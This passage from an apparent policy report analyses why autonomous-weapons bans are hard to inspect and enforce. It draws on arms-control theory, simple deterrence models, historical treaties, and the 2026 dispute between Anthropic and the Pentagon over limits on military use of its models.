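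Countries that buy weapons could start checking them before there is a treaty. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes how African governments often have to trust a supplier's claims about how a weapon identifies targets and when it holds fire. It recommends contracts that require tests by regional experts on delivery and after each software update. Because a buyer has the weapon, it can check much more than a rival could, and it has a strong interest in doing so. It could also insist on a glass box. The tests would show whether the supplier had been honest, but not how the buyer later used the weapon.

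Altmann suggests that states could also try sealed records voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. He would start with simulations, then move to hardware trials like those of the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantlement of a mock nuclear warhead. In a trial with drones, one team could sometimes let the software choose the target and then try to fake the operator's record. A second team would use the hashes and records to try to work out which attacks a person had ordered. The number of fakes it missed would be the first real evidence of how well the scheme works.

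## Why major powers resist inspection and what makes states comply

A government may keep inspectors away from its weapons because it plans to cheat or because it fears what else the inspectors would learn. Two theories of arms control that start from the second motive explain much of the record of older treaties, and they give little reason to hope that autonomous weapons can be inspected. Better inspections alone would not make states comply, because a state that expects no serious penalty has little reason to worry about being caught.

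### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Two rivals could save money and keep the same balance of power by cutting their arsenals in step, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could end its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting it look anywhere, so this fear can't be the whole explanation. But that access would also let the rival find out where to attack.

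An agreement can therefore work only if inspections make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit the weaknesses it has found. Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection. A deal is possible with a country that can safely allow inspections that give a 70 percent chance, but not with one that can safely allow only a 40 percent chance, even if that country has no wish to cheat.

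Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security. Those places could have hidden weapons work, but inspectors would also have learned how to reach Saddam, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

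In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. Yet Britain had already agreed with other naval powers to limit battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could see them in time.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. They calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

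Openness conflicts with safety about as severely as it can in nuclear command and control, where an inspector's findings could help an enemy plan a first strike. For autonomous weapons, the severity depends on what inspectors examine, since targeting code reveals much more than a sealed record. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a state has complied. Each side would have to trust the inspectorate not to leak what it learned, and Iraq's experience is a reason for doubt.

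### Two variables that decide how hard inspection is

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rate each on two variables.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the difference is harder to see.

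*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technology with many uses tends to spread through both, so an inspector checking one kind of drone may also learn about other weapons and commercial secrets. Nuclear power plants are expensive and mostly separate from military activity, which helps explain why many countries let international inspectors into them.

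Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technology that is widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s. Early military and scientific satellites looked different, but later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed.

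| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely do states use it? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser weapons | Yes | Widely | Ban on blinding lasers, no inspectors |
| Landmines | Yes | Widely | Ban, no permanent inspectorate |
| Chemical weapons | With difficulty | Narrowly in armies, widely in industry | Ban with intrusive inspections |
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits, checked by satellite and later also by inspectors |
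| Intermediate-range missiles | Yes | Widely in armies | Ban, with inspections for 13 years |
| Autonomous weapons | With difficulty | Widely | Non-binding text |
| Nuclear command software | Yes, but not whether a human decides | Narrowly | Pledges, no inspectors |

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate landmines separately, so the table uses their rating for conventional explosives. They put drones in the dead zone and expect military AI to end up there too. In the last two rows, this report applies their criteria to weapons and software they did not rate.

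Their first variable makes inspecting for autonomous weapons look easier than it is. An inspector who has established that a drone is military must still determine whether it is a lawful remotely operated weapon or a banned autonomous one. Chemical weapons inspectors don't face quite the same problem, because armies may not keep nerve gas for any kind of attack.

The theory does not fully account for nuclear command software. This software is plainly military and has few uses, a combination that should give the best prospects for arms control, but hardly any government would let a foreigner inspect it. Integration measures how many *other* secrets an inspector might see, whereas here the inspected system is itself one of the most dangerous secrets a country has.

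The theory also explains inspections better than it explains bans. Governments banned biological weapons even though biotechnology is in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support because the convention has no effective verification. That is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to disprove. Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion, although neither of the theory's variables had changed.

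For technology in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. Their advice favours rules on how armies use autonomous weapons, and the Geneva text consists mostly of such rules. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which makes the approach unsuitable for nuclear launches.

### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how detection and punishment work together. A state complies with a ban if

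**p × P > (1 − p) × G**

where p is the probability that others detect a breach, P is the penalty they then impose, and G is the gain from a breach that nobody detects. The model assumes that a detected cheat keeps none of the gain. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | p | P | G | Expected penalty | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, strong penalty | 60% | 30 | 10 | 18 | 4 | Complies |
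| Poor detection | 10% | 30 | 10 | 3 | 9 | Cheats |
| Weak penalty | 60% | 5 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Cheats |
| Weapon that could decide a war | 60% | 30 | 60 | 18 | 24 | Cheats |

Rearranging the formula gives the detection rate a ban needs, G ÷ (G + P). This rate is 25 percent in the first two rows, but rises to 67 percent with either a weak penalty or a decisive weapon. The same inspections that were good enough for an ordinary weapon would then be inadequate.

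"Detection" here has to mean finding evidence that convinces other governments. The chance of finding it may be tiny for a single drone strike, but it grows as strikes are repeated. If investigators had a 2 percent chance of proving each autonomous attack, and the chances were independent, they would have an 87 percent chance of proving at least one of 100. A ban on use is therefore more likely to deter a long campaign than a single surprise attack on a fleet.

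Coe and Vaynman's own condition, for a deal without inspectors, is more elaborate:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k**

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the rival can react.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, and so the most that a cheat can lose.
- W − V is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than under punishment.
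- k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future.

If λ is 0.1, as it might be for a slow missile programme, raising τ from 20 to 80 percent increases the bracket on the left from 0.28 to 0.82, so better monitoring nearly triples the expected loss from cheating. If λ is 0.9, the same improvement increases the bracket only from 0.92 to 0.98, because cheating usually succeeds before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman assume a small λ, which suits battleships and missiles but not an autonomous mode that a crew can switch on in minutes.

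The formula also assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming, because the state wants to use its new weapon as a threat. An army whose weapons had a banned autonomous mode would more likely deny it. Its rivals might then neither prevent nor detect the breach, so the real situation is probably worse than the formula suggests.

### Who would impose the penalty?

The law of treaties allows a state harmed by a serious breach to stop complying with the agreement. This doesn't apply to rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so a state might remain bound by a ban on autonomous weapons that target soldiers even after its enemy broke it. Withdrawal also punishes a violator only if it would lose from an open arms race, and a country with the best autonomous drones might welcome one. Both sides also lose predictability. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*,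 from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, credits several abandoned treaties, including the INF Treaty, with having made the security environment more predictable.

Sanctions work best against small economies. They also hurt the countries that impose them, and few governments could afford to stop trading with China or the United States over a disputed drone strike. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats and the United States imposed sanctions, but Russia did not admit responsibility.

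The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto punishment of itself or an ally. The five permanent members are also the five recognised nuclear powers, so each could block any Council punishment for automating its own launch system.

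Prosecutors could charge individuals instead. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court made the use of blinding lasers a war crime for countries that accept the amendment, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons. Proving that a commander switched on a banned mode might be easier than proving that the commander intended the resulting deaths. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the court, which can usually try their citizens only for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but he still travelled to Shenzhen in November 2026 because China, as a non-member, had no duty to arrest him.

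A government that could punish a breach may prefer not to. In a paper sceptical of arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States accused Russia of a breach but stayed in the treaty for five more years before leaving.

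If other states impose the penalty in only one case out of five, the expected penalty in the first row of the table falls from 18 to 3.6. That is just below the expected gain of 4, so the state cheats, even though the inspections are as good as before. Other states may penalize a permanent Security Council member with a large economy even less often.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

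A company that supplies AI might try to enforce limits that governments do not. The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the department asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the department's demands (Fortune, 2026).

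The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

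Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it considered current AI too unreliable and said using it would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. It called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical later. It offered to work with the department on reliability, but said the department had not accepted.

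The government argued that elected leaders and the military, not a technology company, should decide how to use a weapon. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the armed forces needed full access to any model built into their sensitive systems. The government also feared that a restricted model might shut down during an operation, which is a serious concern once a commander depends on the model. Anthropic's concern about reliability is also serious, and the Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing for the same reason.

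The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the remaining designation and rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was about suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

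Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

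Whoever wins, the dispute has shown that a supplier can do little to restrain a determined government. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Replacing the supplier took roughly half a year and probably cost the company more than the military, since Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In June a presidential memorandum also required suppliers to get government approval before disabling or altering a model that the armed forces depend on. A supplier that discovered a forbidden use therefore could not switch the model off without that approval.

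AI suppliers have the most influence over large models, which few companies can build and which armies use mainly for decision support. But an army can write the targeting software for a cheap drone without an AI company's permission. A limit in an American contract also doesn't bind China or Russia, so it can't reassure American generals the way a treaty might.

### Why the nuclear ban is easier to keep

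A government that lets a machine order a nuclear launch puts its own country at risk from a software error, whereas an army that lets drones choose their targets may win a battle. The invented scores below show how one of two rival countries might rate the two choices (higher is better).

| What the two countries do | Nuclear launch | Battlefield drones |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans in charge | 10 | 10 |
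| Only this country automates | 8 | 12 |
| Only the rival automates | 2 | 2 |
| Both automate | 5 | 5 |

With drones, this country does better by automating, whether or not its rival does. It scores 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps humans in charge, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival automates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty can change the outcome. With nuclear launch, the country prefers to keep humans in charge as long as it is at least 60 percent confident that its rival will do the same. It therefore needs reassurance more than a threat of punishment.

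The difference applies mainly to the narrow ban on machine launch orders. A government that fears a first strike on its leaders does gain something from a system like Perimeter. A ban on AI in early warning would be harder to keep, because each side might expect better software to give it a few more minutes. Autonomous weapons can also cause accidents that neither side wants. If two fleets of drones could start a war on their own, the battlefield scores would be closer to the nuclear ones.

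### When rivals have accepted intrusive limits

The main objection to this pessimism is that rivals have opened their bases to inspectors before. In the first round of INF Treaty talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one production facility and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Coe and Vaynman use the case to show that a better procedure can make inspection safe enough, and it also shows that a government can misjudge the danger for years.

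Domestic politics may help too. *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, describes how uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds of negotiations.

Fear of an accident seems to be a weaker motive for arms control than one might expect. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more willing to negotiate. The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, but talks on freezing missile numbers failed two years later, and they reached a similar agreement only in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that it became possible because military missiles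 had come to look different from space rockets. On either account, fear was not enough until each side could see what the other was building. Satellite images can't show whether a person or software chooses a drone's targets.

Saving money was a stronger motive in the naval treaties, which held down spending on battleships for more than a decade. The same motive works against a ban on small autonomous drones, because they cost less than the soldiers and pilots they replace.

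States also sign agreements to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States might accept a limit on drone swarms if its planners concluded that China could always build more than it could. China would then have less reason to agree, unless it got a limit on some American strength in return.

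Large uncrewed warships are probably the best candidates for such a bargain. They are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, so each side could count the other's with its own satellites. Capping their number would limit the damage autonomous attacks at sea could do, even if neither navy let the other examine its software.
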